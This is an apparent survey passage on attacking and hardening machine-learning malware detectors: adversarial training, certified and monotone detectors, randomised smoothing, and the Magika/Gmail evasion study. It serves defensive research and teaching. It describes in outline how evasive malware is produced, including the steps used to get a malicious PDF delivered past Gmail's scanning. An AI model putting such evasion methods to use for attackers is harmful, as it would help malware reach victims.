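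Searching for evasive versions of real files is also slow. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) reports average times of 5.73 to 169.08 seconds per file for five attack tools. The fastest tool also needs training, which the comparison did not count. At 100 seconds per file, making one altered version of each of 100,000 malicious files would take about 116 days on a machine that handles one file at a time, and each further round would take just as long. A defender can use many machines, but also has to check that the altered files still work.

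In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024), Lucas, Lin and colleagues point out that testing the finished detector also takes a lot of computation. They developed substitutes for a full attack that could identify the most robust detector in a group using about 20–50% of the usual computation.

Changing the feature values directly is much faster, because the defender doesn't have to build any files, but it can produce a worse detector. *URET* (2023) compared the two methods on a detector for the domain names that malware generates automatically. With ordinary training, the detector was 92% accurate on unaltered names and 19% accurate under attack. Training on altered feature lists raised accuracy under attack to 29% but cut ordinary accuracy to 82%. Training on real altered names raised accuracy under attack to 45% and left ordinary accuracy at 92%.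 A likely reason is that many of the altered lists matched no possible name, so the detector lost accuracy by training on inputs that no attacker could send. Domain names are short and easy to alter, however, and training on real altered programs would take much more work.

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) says the effect of adversarial training on real malware detection is poorly understood, because many earlier studies looked at one factor at a time or used weak attacks. Three studies from 2026 test that effect in more detail.

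### Repeating the rounds until the attack fails

In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference repeated rounds make. They trained separate detectors for three families of Windows malware (Mokes, Strab and DCRat), with 250 malicious and 250 benign items for each. The detectors were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and used the 2018 EMBER features.

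The attacks came from MAB-malware, a program that alters Windows files in ways meant to keep them working. It learns by trial and error which types of change tend to get files past the detector. When a file gets through, the program removes any changes that weren't needed to evade detection.

Jurečková and colleagues compared three detectors for each family. The first had only ordinary training. For the second, they ran MAB-malware against the first, added the successful evasions to the training set and retrained once. For the third, they kept attacking the newest detector and retraining on all the evasions collected so far, until the attack found no new ones. They then ran MAB-malware again on each finished detector, using malware held out of training. The table shows the attack success rates.

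| Family | Ordinary training | Retrained once | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

Retraining once stopped most attacks with Mokes but made little difference with DCRat. Jurečková and colleagues write that retraining slightly raised the success rate for DCRat, but their table shows a fall from 96% to 90%. For three consecutive rounds, MAB-malware got all 155 DCRat training files past the latest detector. The attack stopped working only after the detector had trained on all 465 evasive versions. With Strab, the number of new evasions fell from 128 to 118 and then to 25, rose to 99, and finally fell to 1. A defender who stopped after the third round might have thought that the attack had almost stopped working.

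Hardening didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary files in this experiment. Strab's accuracy rose from 90% to 98%, perhaps because the altered files added variety to a small training set.

But the test was small. The percentages fit 48 malicious test files for Mokes, 53 for Strab and 50 for DCRat, so the 1.89% for Strab is a single file. Even an attack that succeeded 6% of the time would fail on all 48 Mokes files in about one test in 20. Jurečková and colleagues also report that repeated rounds raised the average number of queries per successful attack on Strab from about 31 to 3,118, but the later average also seems to come from one file. And if the test set had about as many benign files as malicious ones, it was far too small to show whether a detector meets the 0.1% false positive rate that vendors want.

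The larger limitation is that the same attack program, MAB-malware, supplied both the training examples and the final test. The process therefore exhausted only MAB-malware's ability to find evasions with its own set of changes. Jurečková and colleagues conclude more broadly that it exhausts the attacker's search space and leaves the detector highly resilient to further adaptation, but an attacker with a different tool or one new kind of change might still evade all three hardened detectors. The researchers also chose these malware families because MAB-malware had done well with them before, so its success rates against ordinary detectors are probably higher than they would be for malware in general.

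### Whether protection carries over to another attack

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, by a team at Purdue University, tests hardened detectors against a different kind of attack from the one they trained on. It also covers concept drift, the change over time in what malicious and benign items look like. In the Windows malware the team used, between 27% and 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before.

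The team used AdvDA, a detector designed for this problem. It turns each program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. Each month, the defender retrains the detector on labelled files from March to May 2024 and on 500 labelled files from the current month. Training also pushes the network to represent old and new files so similarly that a second network can't tell them apart, which lets the detector apply more of what it learned from the old files to the new ones. The team tested five monthly updates, each on the following month's files.

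One of the two attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD), had white-box access and followed the gradient to change each pixel by up to about 0.8% of its range in a weaker version and 3.1% in a stronger one. PGD produces an altered image, not a working program. The other, MalGuise, alters real programs by adding harmless detours to the order in which their instructions run. It is a query attack that uses only the detector's score.

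The team fine-tuned AdvDA on one attack or the other. It trained some versions on altered copies of the new files only, and others on altered copies of both old and new files. With the undefended detector, this gave nine configurations. The table gives results for five of them, averaged over the five months and, except for training times, over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

| Training | Strong PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
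|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Weak PGD, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Strong PGD, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training on PGD gave no clear protection against MalGuise. The six detectors trained on PGD let through 10.2% to 15.0% of MalGuise attacks, compared with 12.9% for the undefended detector, and the results varied from month to month by more than these differences. Protection against weak PGD didn't fully carry over to strong PGD. Training on the weak version with both old and new files cut the weak attack's success rate to 3.2%, but the strong attack still succeeded 75.9% of the time.

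Altering the old files as well as the new ones helped much more in training on weak PGD than in training on MalGuise. Detectors trained on weak PGD let through 28.6% of weak attacks when only the new files were altered and 3.2% when both sets were. With MalGuise, altering the old files lowered the attack success rate only from 5.1% to 3.2%, while the share of unaltered malware caught fell by more than half and an update took 24 times as long. The team's explanation is that PGD exploits weaknesses that old and new files share, whereas a successful MalGuise change is specific to one program.

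PGD produced no working programs, so the failure of PGD training against MalGuise matters more in practice than the failure of MalGuise training against PGD. Training on altered features is easier, but it gave no measurable protection against real altered files.

MalGuise was unusually weak here, which left little room for any defence to improve on the undefended detector. It succeeded over 90% of the time against a different detector, which reads a program's raw bytes. The team suggests that AdvDA's image network ignores small local changes. Attacks may also succeed more often on other malware. The weakest of the nine detectors caught less than a third of the malware, so the files that all nine caught were probably the easiest to detect.

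In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Bauer and colleagues (2023) found, by contrast, that training on some attacks also made detectors more robust to others. In most cases, training on a lower-effort version of an attack helped against the full version, and in the best case it reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. The two findings are compatible if protection carries over mainly between attacks that make similar changes. PGD changes every pixel slightly, while MalGuise changes a few places in a program.

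The Purdue team proposes training separate detectors on different attacks and flagging a file if any detector flags it. The team hasn't tested this, and the detectors' false alarms would add up.

### Training against an attack that learns

A defender who can't anticipate every kind of change can still search the known ones more thoroughly. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tried this for Android malware with an attack that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. The attack learns which pieces of code from benign apps to add to a malicious one, and when to submit the result to the detector. Its only feedback from the detector is whether the app was flagged, and it can be trained on a substitute model beforehand. Across seven types of detector and three sets of features, it got an average of 78.8% of malicious apps past the detector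 within 20 queries, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier Android attack.

To harden the detector, McFadden and colleagues used a white-box version of the attacker that also sees the detector's score. They extended a procedure from *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) that runs for 15 rounds. In each round they trained a new attacker from scratch, collected every distinct evasive app it produced while learning, and retrained the detector on all of them. They didn't have to build each app, because they had already worked out how each piece of added code would change the features.

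They compared this with 15 rounds of training on APG, the attack that Pierazzi and colleagues introduced, which always adds the code that seems to help most. Detectors hardened with REPLICANT let through 9.9% of REPLICANT attacks and 16.3% of APG attacks on average. Those hardened with APG let through 62.4% and 35.6% respectively, so training on REPLICANT protected better even against APG. McFadden and colleagues think this is because APG keeps choosing the same few additions, while an attacker that is still learning tries many different combinations.

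Results varied widely between detectors, which the averages don't show. After hardening with REPLICANT, a random forest let through 3.7% of APG attacks, while one of the neural networks let through 51.2%.

Hardening also made the detectors somewhat worse at ordinary detection. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alerts that are correct and has a maximum of 100. Hardening lowered the average score in the first month after training from 80.4 to 74.8. The random forest lost only 1.5 points, but a linear detector already designed to resist evasion fell from 78.7 to 60.8.

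In these tests REPLICANT and APG chose from the same pieces of code, so a detector hardened against one had seen the kinds of change that the other could make. McFadden and colleagues then repeated the hardening with only half of the pieces. When the attacker had only the same half, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time. They gave the missing pieces back to the attacker in steps, and the success rate reached 91.3% with the full set. For detectors hardened with APG, the rate was slightly higher, at 96.1%. Fifteen rounds of hardening against a strong attack therefore gave little protection against an attacker with new pieces of code.

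### Why hardening has to continue

A detector that nobody updates soon becomes unreliable, even without an evasion attack. Detectors that McFadden and colleagues trained on apps from 2021 missed 35.6% of other malware from that year, 63.8% from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. Making a detector robust against disguised versions of old malware is therefore of little use if it misses new, undisguised malware.

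The usual remedy is to keep retraining the detector. McFadden and colleagues simulated monthly updates in which analysts label the 400 apps that the detector is least sure about. But updating on ordinary apps alone can undo earlier hardening, because it changes the detector's parameters without any check on how the new detector handles evasive apps. McFadden and colleagues therefore added a new round of REPLICANT attacks to each update. The table shows results over three years of new apps, averaged across the detectors.

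| Training and updates | F1 score | White-box attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened once, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardened, with new attacks in every update | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates to a hardened detector raised the attack success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding new attacks to each update kept the rate at 0.6%, with almost no drop in F1.

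McFadden and colleagues kept the attacker fixed while the detectors changed. An attacker who also adapted every month would probably succeed more than 0.6% of the time. When they trained new white-box attackers against the hardened detectors in the earlier experiment, 9.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.1% for the fixed attacker here, though the two tests cover different periods and aren't strictly comparable.

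In the objective, drift changes the items the defender averages over, and new techniques enlarge the set A(z). Parameters that worked well in March may work poorly by August, so each update requires new attacks as well as new labels. The Purdue team found that the more practical defences took about three to four and a half times as long to train each month as the undefended detector. Finding new attacks can also require more attacker training over time. With a fixed amount, McFadden and colleagues found hardly any new evasive apps after five rounds, so they doubled it every five rounds.

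More computing power won't reveal a kind of change that the search doesn't include. Analysts have to discover it, often in malware that has already evaded the detector, and add it to the search before the next update.

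## Detectors with provable guarantees

Where adversarial training searches for attacks, a certificate proves that no change within a stated set can alter the detector's decision. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, write the condition as

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x),

where f is the detector's decision on item x and N(x) is the stated set of altered versions.

The proof doesn't apply outside that set. If N(x) contains every file that differs from x by at most 100 bytes, the certificate guarantees nothing about a file that differs by 101. The certificate also doesn't show that the decision is right. If the detector passes a malicious file, a certificate for that file only guarantees that the detector will also pass the other files in N(x). A detector that flags every file has a certificate against every possible change, but it would be unusable.

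Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test items that the detector classifies correctly and provably still would after any change up to a given size. This is a lower limit on accuracy under the worst attack of that size, and accuracy measured under a real attack is an upper limit. Extending the guarantee to a larger set of changes usually lowers the detector's accuracy. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), for example, proves robustness only for small changes to a PDF file's structure, to keep the false positive rate low.

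### Monotone detectors

Attackers can often add content to malware more easily than they can remove it, because the malware needs most of what it already contains. A monotone detector uses this asymmetry by never lowering its score when a feature increases.

Suppose a detector checks whether a file imports an encryption function (x₁), contains a command to delete backups (x₂) and contains a help text (x₃). Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Benign programs often have help texts, so an ordinary detector might learn the score 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃, with a threshold of 4. A ransomware file, which encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment, has the first two features and scores 5. If the attacker adds a help text, the score falls to 3 and the file evades detection. A monotone detector can't use negative weights, so its score might be 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 0x₃, which stays at 5 when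 the help text is added.

The proof for any such weighted sum takes two lines. An attacker who can only add content produces features with x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i. Since no weight wᵢ is negative,

s(x′) − s(x) = Σ wᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0, and so s(x′) ≥ s(x) ≥ τ.

The detector still flags the file no matter how much the attacker adds to it. Decision trees and neural networks have the same guarantee if their scores never fall when a feature's value rises.

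Packing invalidates the first line of the proof. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores it at run time. A static detector that can't read the packed contents may find neither the encryption function nor the command, in which case the features become (0, 0, 0) and the score falls to 0. The attacker can also lower the score by replacing the imported encryption function with their own code, which changes the features to (0, 1, 0) and the score to 2.

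Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, examined which features of an existing detector an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They reversed others. For example, an attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a file but can hardly obtain one, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing. They also replaced the separate features for each packer with a single feature for any packer, because switching packers would otherwise turn one feature off. This left 8 of 13 categories and about half of the 200,000 features.

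Some of these features came from running the program, which makes packing less of a problem. A function the program loads while running still counts as a feature, even if packing hid it in the file. Incer and colleagues also assume that attackers who already use a packer won't stop using it.

They tested the monotone detector on five dates, each time training on earlier scans and testing on later ones. It caught 61.9% of malware on average at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector that used all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They call this gap of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. When they combined the two and flagged any file that either detector flagged, they caught 73% at about the same false positive rate. The monotone detector accounted for 56 points of that, and the other 17 came from the ordinary detector, which an attacker could still evade.

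The guarantee covers altered versions of files that the detector already flags, so it doesn't help with new malware. The monotone detector trained in March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first but only 44% by June 2014, and its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%.

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues applied the idea to MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. They tried to evade detection by appending an unused section to each of 1,000 malicious files. The attack succeeded 95.4% of the time against the ordinary network and 0.6% of the time against one with non-negative weights.

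The expected figure was zero. MalConv fills the space after the end of a file with a special padding value, which the network had learned to treat as slightly malicious. Appended content replaced some of this padding, so even random bytes could make a file look less malicious to the detector. The proof was valid, but it relied on the false assumption that adding bytes to a file only adds features.

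The constraint cut MalConv's accuracy on unaltered files from 94.1% to 89.4%. The loss was larger for one spam filter. Adding seven words to each message got all spam past an ordinary filter trained on a 2006 dataset. A filter with non-negative weights was immune to added words, but its accuracy without an attack was 82.6%, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary filter.

*Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies in which appended content still evaded non-negative MalConv. Some of these results may be due to a flaw in how the detector was built. Fleshman and colleagues had warned that softmax, a common final step, cancels the benefit of non-negative weights, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports that the version released for a competition used softmax.

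Microsoft added its first monotone detectors to its Defender antivirus product in late 2018, citing work by Incer and colleagues. They run beside ordinary detectors and catch less malware overall, but they catch some that the others miss because it has benign-looking features. One example is LockerGoga, ransomware that carried valid digital signatures. Microsoft credits one monotone model with protecting an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else would have blocked, but gives no false positive rate.

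Fleshman and colleagues leave packed malware to dynamic analysis. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same constraint to dynamic analysis, so that adding lines to the log of a program's behaviour cannot lower its score. Malware can respond by checking whether it is being observed and, if so, suppressing its malicious behaviour, which again removes features.

### Voting over altered copies

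Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and takes a majority vote. If an attacker changes only a few bytes, most of the copies may not contain the changed bytes. The defender doesn't have to decide which features an attacker can lower.

Huang and colleagues delete each byte with probability p. The number of changed bytes that the vote can withstand follows from comparing the original file with the attacker's version. Suppose the attacker overwrites r bytes, and the detector deletes the same positions from both files. With probability pʳ it deletes all r changed bytes, and the two copies are then identical. The votes can therefore differ in at most a share 1 − pʳ of the copies. If μ is the share of the original's copies that the detector calls malicious, the share for the altered file is at least

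μ − (1 − pʳ).

The majority holds as long as this is at least ½, which gives

r ≤ log(3/2 − μ) / log p.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and overwritten bytes. If p is 0.995 and every copy looks malicious, the certificate covers up to 138 changed bytes. If only 90% of the copies look malicious, it covers up to 101. The detector can't examine every possible copy, so it estimates μ from a sample of roughly a thousand, and the certificate therefore holds with high probability rather than certainty.

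Deleting 99.5% of a 250,000-byte program leaves only about 1,250 bytes in each copy, but accuracy on one dataset fell only from 98.9% to 96.5%, with a median certificate of 137 bytes. Raising the deletion rate to 99.9% extended the median certificate to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7%. The trade-off was worse on a second dataset, where accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% for a median certificate of 68 bytes.

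The defender can also require fewer malicious votes to flag a file. Huang and colleagues did this and raised the median certificate for malicious decisions to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy. By the formula, a certificate of that size corresponds to flagging a file when only about 5% of its copies look malicious.

Gibert and colleagues certify much larger changes by assuming that the attacker puts them in one place. Their detector cuts a file into chunks of z bytes, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote, with ties counting as malicious. An inserted or overwritten block of b bytes can affect at most

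Δ = ⌈b/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. Inserted content can add Δ benign votes, so the malicious chunks must outnumber the benign ones by at least Δ. Overwriting can also take away Δ malicious votes, so the margin must be 2Δ. The detector first pads each section of the program to a whole number of chunks, so that an insertion doesn't shift everything after it. It classifies every chunk and doesn't need to sample, so the certificate is exact.

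A 100,000-byte file has 196 chunks of 512 bytes. If 150 look malicious and 46 benign, the margin is 104, enough to withstand an inserted block of 52,736 bytes or an overwritten block of 26,112. But if the attacker overwrites two bytes at a time in scattered places, each edit may affect two chunks, so 27 edits can exceed what the certificate covers.

The table compares the two methods. The figures for Gibert and colleagues are for MalConv with 512-byte chunks, on files of up to one megabyte.

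| Method | Changes covered | Certified size |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, simple majority | Any edits, anywhere in the file | Median of 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the file |
| Huang and colleagues, fewer malicious votes needed | Any edits, anywhere in the file | Median of up to 582 bytes for malicious decisions |
| Gibert and colleagues | One inserted block | 85.6% certified accuracy at half the file's size, 0% at its full size |
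| Gibert and colleagues | One overwritten block | 85.2% certified accuracy at a quarter of the file's size, 0% at half |

Attackers can add far more than a few hundred bytes. Gibert and colleagues tested attacks that added 5,000 and 10,000 bytes, and Fleshman and colleagues' attack reached its full success rate against ordinary MalConv once it appended content equal to about 25% of a file's size. The chunk method covers additions of that size for most files. With 10,000 added bytes, its certified accuracy on 500 malicious files was 95.4%, and the attack reduced its actual accuracy to 95.8%, only 0.4 percentage points above that guaranteed minimum. But if an attacker doubles a file's size, the added chunks can outvote the originals, and packing and rewriting can change nearly every chunk.

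A certificate of 128 bytes still has some value. Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of rules for YARA, a tool that matches files against patterns written by analysts, and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each. An attacker could therefore defeat most of those rules with changes that a certificate of this size would cover. Smoothing also helped beyond the certified distance, and four of six published attacks succeeded least often against the smoothed detector.

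Gibert and colleagues report much worse results for random deletion. Adding 10,000 bytes cut the method's accuracy on malware from 97.8% to 73.8%, below the 85.0% of the undefended network. But this wasn't a fair test of the method, because they deleted only 3% of each file, while Huang and colleagues deleted at least 90%. At 3%, the formula gives a certificate of zero bytes even when every copy looks malicious.

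The chunk method resembles one that Saha, Wang and colleagues had already adapted to MalConv in *DRSM* (2023). They found their version robust "to some extent" against nine attacks, including some that the certificate didn't cover. Huang and colleagues object that few malware attacks are confined to a single block, and that many published attacks can get around a certificate that holds only for such attacks.

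Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply smoothing to the EMBER features instead of the bytes. They divide the 2,381 features into groups of about 50. The detector then classifies 50 copies of a file's features and takes a vote, with each copy keeping 80% of the groups and having a little noise added. A strong guarantee is difficult because a changed group is missing from only 20% of the copies, so in the worst case the malicious vote could fall from 100% to 20%. Without further assumptions about the detector, the vote can't guarantee detection when an attacker can change even one group at will, and adding a little text to a file can affect several.

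### ERDALT

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, drop the limit on size. Their attacker can apply transformations from a permitted set M as often as they like. A detector is robust if no sequence of these transformations can turn a flagged program into one that passes.

They first prove the general form of the monotone argument, which is that a monotone detector is robust if no transformation in M can lower any feature. They then prove a kind of converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a preprocessing step followed by a monotone function. A defender can therefore consider only detectors of this form without missing any robust ones.

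The converse shows that suitable preprocessing exists if a robust detector exists, but it gives no way to find either. The preprocessing step could simply compute the robust detector's own score, which the monotone function would then pass on unchanged. The proof also assumes that permitted changes never lower the score, while the definition only requires flagged files to stay flagged. Replacing the score with the yes-or-no decision makes the proof match the definition.

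ERDALT is an attempt to learn the preprocessing from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can swap one file-opening function for an equivalent one. If a program calls the first function three times and never calls the second, its counts are (3, 0), and one swap changes them to (2, 1). The first count has fallen, so a monotone detector could lose its guarantee. But the sum is still 3, so a detector that uses the sum instead isn't affected.

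ERDALT learns such combinations with a linear layer L, which computes weighted sums of the features, and feeds them to a monotone neural network. If δ is the change that a transformation makes to the features, training pushes L(δ) to be at least zero for every δ in the examples. After n transformations,

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0,

where P is the original program and P′ the altered one. None of the combined features has fallen, so the monotone network's score can't fall either.

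This proof requires a finite list of possible changes δ, all known during training, and a linear layer that satisfies the condition for every change on the list. Real transformations rarely fit such a list. For example, adding the same text to two programs changes their byte proportions by different amounts because the programs differ in size and content. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as empirically robust rather than certified.

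They trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign files and tested ordinary detection on 55,000 malicious files from other families and 4,611 benign ones. Each defence could learn from 1,033 evasive examples. To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught, limiting each attack to 60 seconds.

The table gives the share of files for which every attack failed to evade the detector. The paper's definition of robustness reverses this, but the intended meaning is clear from its discussion. AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing would give 50%.

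| Features | Detector | AUC | No attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER | ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
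| EMBER | Random forest with adversarial training | 97.6% | About 95% |
| EMBER, only features that no example lowered | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |

Of these detectors, only the monotone trees with hand-chosen features have a proof that doesn't depend on a sample of attacks, and they are by far the worst at ordinary detection. Their 40 features include the numbers of sections and imported functions, which Gimenez and colleagues consider hard to reduce without the malware's source code. It is reasonable to assume that a criminal who rents finished malware lacks that code, but the malware's author has it. An attacker without the code may still be able to lower the import count by packing the malware, since a packer works on finished programs and can hide their imports.

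The monotonicity constraint did not help by itself. With ordinary EMBER features, the monotone network was easier to evade than the unconstrained one, because attackers can lower many of those features. Adding the linear layer raised robustness from 71.5% to 96.0%, and AUC also recovered.

The results don't support the claim in Help Net Security's *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (2025) that ERDALT outperformed adversarial training. A random forest with adversarial training was about as robust as ERDALT and had an AUC 4.6 points higher. Discarding every feature that an example attack had lowered gave a random forest that beat ERDALT on both measures. Combining ERDALT with adversarial training stopped every attack, but AUC fell to 85.5%, about six points below the undefended network.

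With only 200 files, a difference of half a percentage point is a single file. A detector that stopped every attack could still have a true failure rate of about 1.5%. All the attacks came from one software package, and none was designed around ERDALT's linear layer. Aditya Sood of the network company Aryaka told Help Net Security that ERDALT should be one layer among several defences.

### Why no detector can be perfect

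A defender cannot extend the stated set to include every computer virus without also flagging some harmless programs. Viruses are programs that spread by copying themselves into others. In *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984), Fred Cohen proved that detecting them is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it is a virus.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a perfect detector D exists. A programmer could then write a program V that contains D and runs it on V. If D classifies V as a virus, V does nothing. If D classifies V as not a virus, V infects other programs. D is wrong in both cases, so it can't be perfect.

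The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but it doesn't establish how often a detector must be wrong about the files that people receive. The mistake that the proof forces on a detector may also do little harm in practice. A real detector could flag V because V contains code for infecting other programs. V would then do nothing, so the flag would be a false alarm, but a false alarm about such a program would harm almost nobody.

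## Withholding information from the attacker

A certificate holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the detector, but it covers only a stated set of changes. A defender can also try to stop attackers from learning enough to find an evasive item, by keeping the deployed model secret, adding randomness that attackers can't predict, or watching for series of queries that look like an attack in progress. These measures make the detector's weak points harder to find but don't remove them.

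Nasr and colleagues tested secrecy and randomisation in detail on a public model that Google was using in Gmail. They first attacked the model, then tried out ways to protect it.

### The public model in Gmail's scanning system

Running the most advanced malware scanners on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail checks attachments in stages. It first runs a fast signature check. If that finds nothing, other software identifies the file's type and routes the file to one or more specialised scanners, such as those for PDFs or Windows programs.

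One of the routing tools is Magika, a neural network that Google developed to identify file types. The version in the study recognised 113 types. It read only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 from each of the beginning, middle and end, and assigned each type a probability. Google reported that Magika let it send 11% more files to its specialised scanners for malicious documents.

Because Gmail used Magika to choose a scanner, an attacker could keep a malicious PDF away from the PDF scanner by making Magika misidentify it. Fooling Magika is much easier than making the PDF look harmless to a scanner built for PDFs. Magika isn't itself a malware detector, and its developers never claimed that it could withstand deliberate attacks.

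Because Magika was open source, Nasr and colleagues had white-box access to it. With Google's permission, they sent test files through Gmail and confirmed that the production version behaved like the public one.

### From 13 changed bytes to one delivered file

The researchers first attacked Magika alone, without requiring the altered files to work. They used the gradient to find the bytes that most affected Magika's output, tried new values for them, kept the best change and repeated. Their test set contained 1,130 files, ten of each type. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify a file about 90% of the time. Magika reads only a small part of a large file, so five bytes make up about 0.3% of its input even when the file is several megabytes long.

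Changes like these can make a file unusable. A PDF must normally begin with a particular marker, and other formats contain lengths or checksums that must match the contents. In a second test, the researchers therefore changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments. Across seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, changing 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases. With no limit on the number of bytes changed, the attack always succeeded.

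The 90% figure is the share of files that Magika misidentified, not the share of malware that Gmail would deliver. Nasr and colleagues describe getting one file delivered, which took more than evading Magika. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products didn't detect, so that the signature check wouldn't stop it. They removed the .pdf extension because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. They also altered the file so that older file-type tools would misidentify it. Gmail then delivered it to a second account they controlled.

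The missing extension makes the file less useful to an attacker. It still opened in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have to restore the extension first. The researchers also don't report sending the PDF with its extension removed but its bytes unchanged, so it is hard to know how much the misrouting contributed to the delivery.

### A secret copy of the model

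The simplest remedy is to retrain the model and keep the new copy secret. Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the copy ends up with different parameters even if its design stays the same. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers knew the design and training method and could collect similar data, but couldn't see the parameters. These attackers therefore had to rely on transfer attacks from substitute models.

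Transfer attacks using one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time when they changed ten bytes, compared with at least 90% for attackers who had white-box access and changed the same number of bytes.

Transfer attacks work because models trained on similar data often respond to changes in similar ways. Let g be the gradient of the secret model's score for the correct file type, and h the gradient of the substitute's score. An attacker who follows the substitute makes a small change δ = −ηh, where η is the size of the step. This changes the secret model's score by about

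g · δ = −η g · h = −η ‖g‖ ‖h‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The secret model's score falls if the angle is less than 90 degrees, and it falls fastest if the gradients point the same way.

Attackers can do better by training several substitutes and looking for a change that misleads all of them. A simplified model shows why this helps. Suppose each substitute's gradient is the secret gradient plus a random part that is r times as long, and the random parts are independent. Averaging over n substitutes cancels much of the randomness, and the angle between the average and the secret gradient satisfies

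cos θ ≈ 1 / √(1 + r²/n).

If r is 2, the cosine is 0.45 with one substitute and 0.89 with 16. A cosine of 1 would mean that the attacker has the secret gradient itself. Real gradients don't divide this neatly, but the experiments showed the same pattern. Adding one substitute helped noticeably, and with enough of them the transfer attack worked almost as well as a white-box attack. The attacker mostly needs computing power for this, and can reuse the substitutes for every later file.

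The researchers also gave the secret model a different design, changing the number and sizes of its layers. An attacker with one substitute then had to change more bytes. Attackers who trained substitutes with a variety of designs did better, but still couldn't be sure of evading the secret model.

### Hiding what the model reads

A secret model can also read different parts of the file, and changing a byte outside those parts does not affect its output. Nasr and colleagues moved each of Magika's three segments by up to a few hundred bytes and varied their lengths, keeping the total at 1,536 bytes. This made it much harder for an attacker with a single substitute model to transfer attacks to the secret one.

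But there were so few plausible positions that attackers could cover them. With up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading randomly chosen positions, the attack success rate rose above 90%. Attackers who could also query the deployed model used its answers to narrow down the positions, so they needed less computing power.

Adversarial training had the weakness described earlier, in that the secret model resisted only about as many changed bytes as it had seen in training. Attacks that changed more bytes succeeded almost every time. Training on attacks of up to ten bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training on up to 15 bytes lowered it below 90%. A mail provider that handles billions of messages would misroute a great many files at that error rate. Attackers could also train their substitute models adversarially.

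Another defence, similarity unpairing, changes the public model instead of the secret one. The defender trains the public model to stay accurate while making its gradients differ from the secret model's, by minimising

L + λ cos θ,

where L is the ordinary loss, θ is again the angle between the gradients and λ sets how much the angle matters. If cos θ is close to zero, a small change that misleads the public model should have little effect on the secret one. This worked against attackers who used only the public model. Attackers who knew about the defence trained further models with the same method, and the number of bytes they needed for a 90% success rate fell sharply.

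### A secret key

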